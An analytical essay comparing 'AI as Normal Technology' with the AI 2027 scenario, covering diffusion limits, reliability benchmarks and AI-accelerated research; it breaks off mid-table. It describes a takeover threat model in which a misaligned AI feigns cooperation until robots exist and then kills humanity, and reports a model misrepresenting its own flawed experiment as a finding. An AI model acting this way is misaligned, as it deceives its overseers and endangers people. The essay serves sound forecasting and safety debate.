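# "AI as Normal Technology": Slow Diffusion, Human Dependence and the Chance of AI Takeover

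## The essay and the view it opposes

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that artificial intelligence will change the economy and society profoundly but slowly, over decades, because products, organisations and laws change more slowly than AI models do. They oppose the view that AI will soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, and will then transform the world within a few years. The best-known version of that view is the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which appeared twelve days before the essay.

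### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to mean a powerful general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species. Their statement that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool, and deny that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence helps anyone understand its effects on society. They try to predict the median outcome for the foreseeable future, without attaching probabilities. They recommend building up society's ability to absorb shocks, which they call resilience, and avoiding drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence.

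A reader can accept the description, agreeing that the chatbots of 2025 were tools, and still doubt the prediction about the systems of 2035. The prediction and the prescription are harder to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think human choices could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This makes the thesis harder to test, because if the forecast fails, the reasoning behind it may have been wrong, or people may not have taken the advice.

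Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they predict. Their essay describes a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and controlling AI systems takes up a growing share of people's work, but they decline to predict what comes after that. They compare their position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. A reader worried about takeover may care most about what happens after the period the essay covers.

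The title has misled people, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide partly to correct this. They do not mean that there is "nothing to see here" or that the future is predictable. In their view, a technology's social effects emerge from how people use it, and nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that flattering chatbots sometimes feed, while the widely forecast AI manipulation of elections had not materialised when they wrote. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 published a forecast of the years to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but his is relevant because they are arguing with him.

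Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and says that he does not have something like a hammer or a toothbrush in mind. They also expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the essay rose, they warned new readers that they might have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat a weak model as evidence for their thesis or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

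The remaining claim is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, that many steps lie between a better model and a changed society, and that individuals, firms and governments can intervene at those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "very weak claim", close to a tautology for anyone who shares their view of how AI affects society. If it were the whole thesis, it would be hard to see where *AI 2027* disagrees. The contested part is the further claim that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

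Narayanan and Kapoor add that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to the spread of AI. The safety argument is that AI systems can be controlled without a scientific breakthrough. Control here means keeping a system's actions within limits by means outside the model, whether or not the model has the aims its makers intended.

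### Four stages, from a model to a changed economy

The framework adapts diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new technologies spread. It divides a technology's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Software engineering, the example in Narayanan's keynote, illustrates all four stages.

Invention is the development of new AI methods that improve what AI can do. An example is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text, including code. Innovation is the development of products and applications. Programmers got little use out of language models on their own, but the coding agent, a product that lets them apply a model's abilities to real software, changed their work.

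Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use such a product. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", asking for a program in plain words and accepting more or less what came back, and then worked out stricter methods for software that customers rely on. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads and deepens. For a disruptive technology, it includes changes to jobs, firms, norms and laws. Narayanan calls this last stage "adaptation" in the keynote. He speculates that software will become far more personal, with programs made for one team instead of billions of people, and that development may move from software companies to the firms that use the software. He says that this stage had not really started as of July 2026, even though software engineers took up AI earlier than most.

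In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage with its own kind of measurement: benchmarks for AI methods, "uplift studies" (which measure how much a product helps its users) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. Under this framework, it is unsurprising for a model to set a benchmark record while the economic indicators hardly move. The slides also list speed limits for every stage, which are factors outside the AI model that slow the stage down, such as safety testing, regulation or physical experiments.

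Deployment is a narrower term than diffusion, and people often confuse the two. A company deploys a capability by making it available in a product, which the maker of a popular chatbot can do for hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Diffusion depends on how many of those people use the capability, for how long and for what. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is spreading quickly arises because some people measure access while others measure use.

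### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and gave it two endings. "AI as Normal Technology" was not a reply to *AI 2027*. Its publication date depended on a Knight Institute symposium, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the timing as pure coincidence.

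The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI models to do AI research. In early 2026 a model named Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress, its discovery of better ways to build and train AI, 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI help. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By September the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and able to think roughly fifty times as fast, and progress runs at about fifty times its unaided pace. Superintelligence follows by early 2028, according to Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. The physical economy doesn't change much until then. The United States and China, each afraid of losing a race, then let their AI systems direct factories and build robots, and by about 2029 machines do most of the economy's work.

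Recursive self-improvement drives the story. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for some friction in this process. OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments, so its enormous AI workforce speeds up progress by a factor of only fifty.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it can do so without hating anyone. In AI 2027, training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and except in a few subjects where answers can be checked, it cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. AI 2027 compares the result to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as he must. In the darker ending, the AI cooperates with people until enough robots exist, then kills everyone with a biological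 weapon.

That ending is a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. In the other ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials directs an obedient superintelligence. This concentrates power dangerously, but people hold it, so the problem is different from an AI takeover.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI has a reason to wait for robots. Until they exist, it is in a state of human dependence, meaning that it needs human work to supply its power, chips, repairs and physical production. Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that unaligned superintelligences would want rapid automation because having their own factories and machines would let them kill everyone "without the lights going out". *AI 2027* thus accepts that an AI could outthink everyone and still need people, but it expects this dependence to last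 a few years at most.

*AI 2027* is a scenario its authors find plausible, though most of them expected events to move more slowly. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both teams, gives three of those authors' median dates for "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It defines this as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out. Even with these later dates, the two camps are decades apart. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next fifty years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent.

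### The exchanges since April 2025

The two teams have argued in public and in private, and on unusually good terms.

- **By September 2025:** Kapoor had debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan had debated Kokotajlo. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had discussed whether AI progress has a speed limit.
- **Summer 2025:** Alexander replied for the scenario's authors in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses.
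- **9 September 2025:** Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide. They declined to answer Alexander point by point, on the ground that he had located the disagreement in the wrong places.
- **November 2025:** The joint statement appeared. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft. It grew out of a two-day workshop at which the participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any.
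- **9 July 2026:** Narayanan gave his keynote in Seoul at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research meetings.
- **9 October 2026:** The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Narayanan for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), and asked whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something closer to earlier technologies.
- **10 November 2026:** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. Part of its work will be to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

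Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning the essay into a book. In September 2025 they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. In their index of essays, *at a glance*, they call it only "our next book" and give no title or publication date.

Everyone in these exchanges can agree that AI needs human labor now, but they disagree about how long that will last. The answer depends on whether the limits outside an AI system would still hold once the system could improve itself. It is also unclear whether AI's dependence on people protects them. An AI that cannot keep its own power stations running has a reason to keep their operators alive, but it may have an equally good reason to keep them cooperative until it can replace them.

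## Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly

How long AI will need people depends partly on how fast it moves from the laboratory into work that people now do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades because they see speed limits at every stage, and lifting one leaves the others in place. In late 2026, some of these limits look weaker than others. The gap between models and useful products is closing quickly, while the limits on learning and testing in the physical world have weakened less.

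### From a model to a product that works

Language models can pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan replies in his World Bank slides that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. The problem is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The exam works fairly well for human graduates, because someone who can answer the questions can usually learn the rest of the job. A model may answer them without the other abilities that a person who can answer them usually has.

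Reliability is a separate obstacle. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, may succeed nine times in ten and still be unfit to handle refunds alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far reliability lags behind capability. Narayanan is also an author, so he and Kapoor were testing their own claim.

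Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed the format of the data. They scored the results on twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

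Outcome consistency, one of these metrics, sets a demanding standard. An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five out of five attempts scores 1, but four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to measure repeatability, not capability.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer of the airline's rules. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of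 attempting a task.

I would not read too much into the flat trend.

A model's consistency score can fall when the model improves. If it goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two benchmarks, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick (2026), who had early access to Fable 5.2, reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This is one user's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that the mid-2026 result still holds.

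The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee.

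Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 per cent as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating so little text that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch an error like that, a reviewer has to understand the experiment about as well as someone who could design it properly. But Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

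In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. This supports Narayanan's point about validity, since even the top scorers fell short on real work. It gives less support to a forecast that AI will take decades to spread. In an earlier test, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own job to AI. It failed every task, but according to Hong and colleagues, he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

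Evidence from freelance work supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later completed 15.8 per cent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

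### From a product to routine use

People need time to learn how to use even a good AI product. They have to learn where it fails, which of its answers to check and which tasks to keep for themselves. Where mistakes would be serious, organisations also want to test a product before they rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Alexander quotes this evidence at length in his reply for the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the lag to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting. Their example is a tool that Epic, a medical software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate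 in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without the budget, medical director's decision, technical staff and training sessions that a hospital needs to adopt a sepsis tool. He also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owner withdrew it briefly, and millions of people then continued asking it factual questions.

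This is a good objection to the general claim that fear of errors holds AI back, but a weaker one when the claim is only about AI that works unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers adopted coding assistants despite their unreliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan can likewise review its answer before acting on it. A hospital that let the chatbot prescribe would lose that safeguard, so it would have much more reason to test the chatbot first.

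### From use to reorganisation

Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the order of the work. American factories did this on a large scale only in the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. The delay was partly sensible, since the old buildings still worked and nobody yet knew the best layout for new ones.

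A firm that gives its staff chatbots but keeps every form, meeting and approval may be at the same stage as a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout. But the forty years that factories took to electrify is a poor estimate for AI, because office work needs fewer new buildings, new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, and AI, unlike an electric motor, can help plan the reorganisation.

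In 2025, American officials were still planning to get rid of floppy disks and paper strips in air traffic control, long after better technology existed. They cannot stop flights while they replace the system, and each new part has to work with the old parts around it. A more capable AI model would not remove either difficulty.

### Learning and testing in the physical world

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after a few hours of training. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers use a similar loop. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. This loop took more than two decades. Unlike a mistake in a practice game of chess, a driving mistake can kill someone, so developers can make each round of driving only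 slightly more demanding than the last. They need evidence from quiet streets before they try busy ones, and from busy streets before they try freeways.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how far the loop had got by late 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities where the service was open to the public. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) says the company was adding that area within a week in October.

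These data still show the cautious rounds. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months, and its California rides in July and August fell below June's level. The regulator had to approve its expansion to 18 counties, and the company promised to move into them gradually. Its remote staff still helped cars about four times per hundred rides, and nearly half of all miles were driven without a passenger. But a technology can spread quickly after two decades of preparation. Growth of 50 per cent a year, if it lasted ten years, would increase ridership more than fiftyfold.

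Alexander objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He concludes that self-driving took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and he sees no reason why future AI should remain so inefficient, or why it couldn't learn more efficiently than people. A learner who drives for twenty hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Waymo's cars cover about 80,000 times that distance every quarter, or 50 million miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Most of those miles are driven to carry passengers or position cars, not to train the software, but the comparison suggests that AI may have a lot of room to improve.

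The objection is strong on how AI learns, but it doesn't address how to prove what a system has learned. Even if a car learned to drive perfectly overnight, nobody else would know yet. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing this way that the fleet is safer than human drivers would therefore take about 300 million miles without a death, or six quarters at Waymo's present pace. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but the developer would have to put more cars on the road before it had shown that they were safe.

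Teenagers get a licence after a short test because examiners already know a lot about how humans drive. A fault in self-driving software also affects every car that shares it, whereas a bad teenage driver crashes one car.

Alexander could answer that developers do not have to wait for deaths, because minor collisions are more common and give evidence sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, its lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. Simulation can also help, and a government in a hurry may accept less proof. These answers suggest that each round of testing takes months or years, and that much of the two decades was spent building cars that could drive at all. More efficient learning could have shortened that work.

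The need for experiments on people sets a firmer limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot get beyond existing human knowledge in medicine or social science without such experiments, and that societies will not, and should not, let AI developers expand them rapidly. A better AI might spare researchers many failed trials by choosing more promising drugs or finding an early sign that predicts survival, but they would still have to wait five years to learn whether a drug keeps patients alive that long.

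Economic policy is harder still, because a government has only one economy to try it on. Alexander treats social knowledge as a skill like any other, and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn it from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. An AI might learn a great deal from them about how people behave now, but someone would usually have to try a new policy to find out how people would behave under it. Alexander accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories, but he expects AI to overcome them by helping with planning and bureaucracy.

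### What the adoption figures measure

By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labor productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. They also doubt that AI is spreading faster than personal computers did. Although only 20 per cent of adults had a computer within three years of the first mass-market models, a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

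Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that found AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion is only a partial answer, because these people had chosen to use AI, not just gained access to it. But the percentages count someone who asked one question the same as someone who asks fifty a day, and they do not show whether hospitals or law firms had changed how they work.

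Hours of use are an imperfect measure too. Alexander notes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed shopping. Agents make the problem worse, because an employee who spends ten minutes setting an agent to work overnight adds only ten minutes to the hours of AI use, even if the agent does a full day's work. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, the agent would have saved two and a half minutes.

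Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled since 2024, which weakens the argument that most people use it only now and then. Even so, if the upper estimate of the share of work hours that involve AI had doubled to 7 per cent, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of only 1.75 per cent. A gain of 10 per cent would need AI in 40 per cent of work hours, or a much larger saving per hour.

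Evidence from particular jobs is mixed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, even though apparently no one has identified anything that radiologists do better than AI. By contrast, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though the timing alone does not prove that Waymo is the cause.

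Software that reads medical scans and driverless taxis differ in how much of the job they do by themselves. A hospital that buys the software still has to decide who checks the readings, who talks to the patient and who is liable for a mistake. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi gets the whole service and has nothing to reorganise. AI may therefore spread slowly through an occupation until it can work without supervision, and much faster after that.

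## Whether AI that improves itself would remove the limits

Unlike most workers, AI researchers make the tool that might replace them. If AI could do their work without supervision, they could use it at once, and each improvement might bring the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Alexander calls this the key disagreement between the two teams. In his 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, he put recursive self-improvement two to ten years away and expected it to produce models so capable that current judgements about what AI cannot do would stop mattering. He complained that the essay treated it as "something of a sideshow".

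### From the labs to everyone else

The story in *AI 2027* needs only the AI labs, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. It would hardly change if hospitals took another thirty years to do so, which is why Alexander's claim that the boldest adopters set the pace does not depend mainly on doctors who consult chatbots.

In the first step of Alexander's scenario, AI labs start using each new model as soon as they have it. They face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and not much else holds them back. Most of the speed limits described in "AI as Normal Technology" apply to a lab's customers, so Alexander thinks they would slow the lab itself much less. In the second step, automated research speeds up progress until the lab has a superintelligence. In the third, the lab uses the superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing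 bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Governments and armed forces matter because they can remove obstacles for others. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also points to $800 million of contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, which *AI 2027* had forecast only for late 2026. Neither figure shows what the users did with AI or how much it changed their work.

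Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Alexander appreciates their honesty but thinks the gap is serious, because the American armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies, and a government that fears losing an arms race has a reason not to restrain those companies. This is a good objection, since the essay relies on caution and regulation to slow AI down where mistakes would do serious harm, and a general who expects the enemy to use AI may accept risks that a hospital would refuse. But an army is also a large bureaucracy, and it has to reorganise itself around a new technology as other organisations do.

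The third step is the weakest. Some obstacles are permissions, which officials can grant faster if someone persuades them or does the paperwork. Others are waiting times, such as the length of a drug trial, which a superintelligence could not shorten by persuasion.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

When Alexander wrote his reply, the second step was mostly a forecast. By late 2026 there were measurements, nearly all of them from one company.

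Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports internal data from the company, which develops the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

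METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not rule out 1.3 times or three times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

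Eight times the code therefore came with at most four times the output and less than twice the progress. Narayanan offers an explanation for software engineering in his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. Coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into other systems and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the time for coding and debugging to zero, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. The low end of METR's range is below 1.5, but its central estimate is above it, which suggests that AI at Anthropic helps with more than code, or that code was a larger part of the work there.

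Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

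The evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Because the human choices were selected for being poor and the judge was itself a Claude model, the results show improvement between models but are little evidence of whether they have better judgement than researchers.

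METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published part depends on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Bot Mutiny gives a growth rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, but reasonable changes to the analysis move this figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. For all developers together, it was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

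If Anthropic stayed at twice its old speed, it would do ten years of research in five, but the scenario in *AI 2027* requires each gain to produce a larger one. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reads METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but about a year of faster progress is a short time in which to encounter one. Anthropic lists chip production and the growth of the electricity grid as possible constraints, although it considers a stall unlikely.

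Even so, the measurements have weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's positions. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, partly because AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they once neglected neural networks. They cited an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Anthropic answers that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI can do a lot of that work without being good at developing unfashionable ideas.

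The essay also predicted a gradual increase in automation with no sudden moment of self-improvement. Alexander agrees that there will be no sudden moment, but he points out that an exponential curve is also continuous and can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

### Limits that a better design would not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, because they mainly dispute the third step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external and a better technical design cannot overcome them.

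In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He says that none of the four implies any of the others. If a company announces that an AI built its own successor, the company might mean that a language model proposed thousands of small changes and kept those that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine tuning of a model's settings. Or the company might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. Narayanan thinks self-improvement could soon increase speed and efficiency a lot, because a computer can check them, but creativity much less, because nobody knows how to test it.

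His example of an external limit is again medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Trials would delay cures, but they would not slow the AI's own improvement, because a lab doesn't need patients to train a better model. Self-improvement does not logically imply superintelligence, but the argument in *AI 2027* depends only on the weaker claim that it makes superintelligence likely.

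Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the AI itself appears in the joint statement in Asterisk, where they describe strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They think labs could not build it by scaling up language models, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, and its progress would depend on how quickly that feedback arrived. A model can practise writing code that runs faster all night, because each attempt can be timed. To learn to run a company well, on their view, it would need companies to let it try and years to see the results.

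The whole dispute depends on whether this is true, and neither team has shown much evidence. The claim seems plausible for abilities that depend on slow or private feedback. But an AI lab is a real organisation with budgets, long projects and failures, so an AI that did more of the lab's work would get real feedback without waiting for the rest of the economy. That feedback might make it an excellent AI researcher even if it remained a poor hospital manager.

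In the main text of the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework holds even if AI improves itself. In a footnote, however, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". By July 2026, Narayanan had moved this concession to the start of his keynote, where he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He also said that he was not losing much sleep over that possibility.

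This concession gives METR's finding some weight by their own standards. They told readers not to become more sceptical of their views whenever a lab announces a breakthrough, which is fair if the breakthrough is just a better model. A model that helps build its successors faster is closer to the case they worry about. The full case may come soon if Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is right. He told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a 60 per cent or higher chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. He has better information than most people, but he also has a commercial interest in the matter.

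### What the two teams agreed in November 2025

In the joint statement, *AI 2027* accepts that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI learns to do one task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Within AI research, automating one part leaves another as the bottleneck, so progress accelerates, but not dramatically. Strong AGI would end this pattern because, by definition, it could learn the next task too, and better than the people who moved to it.

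Conversely, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is the closest they come to a dated test. It is less strict than it looks, because they allow that their framework might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, and they have argued elsewhere that even in hindsight, people may not know whether someone has built AGI.

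The two teams may already have been too cautious about the period before strong AGI. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic has said only that it may be about to. The *AI 2027* team had allowed for this in a footnote to the joint statement, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

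Their forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later. The table gives median dates for strong AGI and, from 2026, for an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
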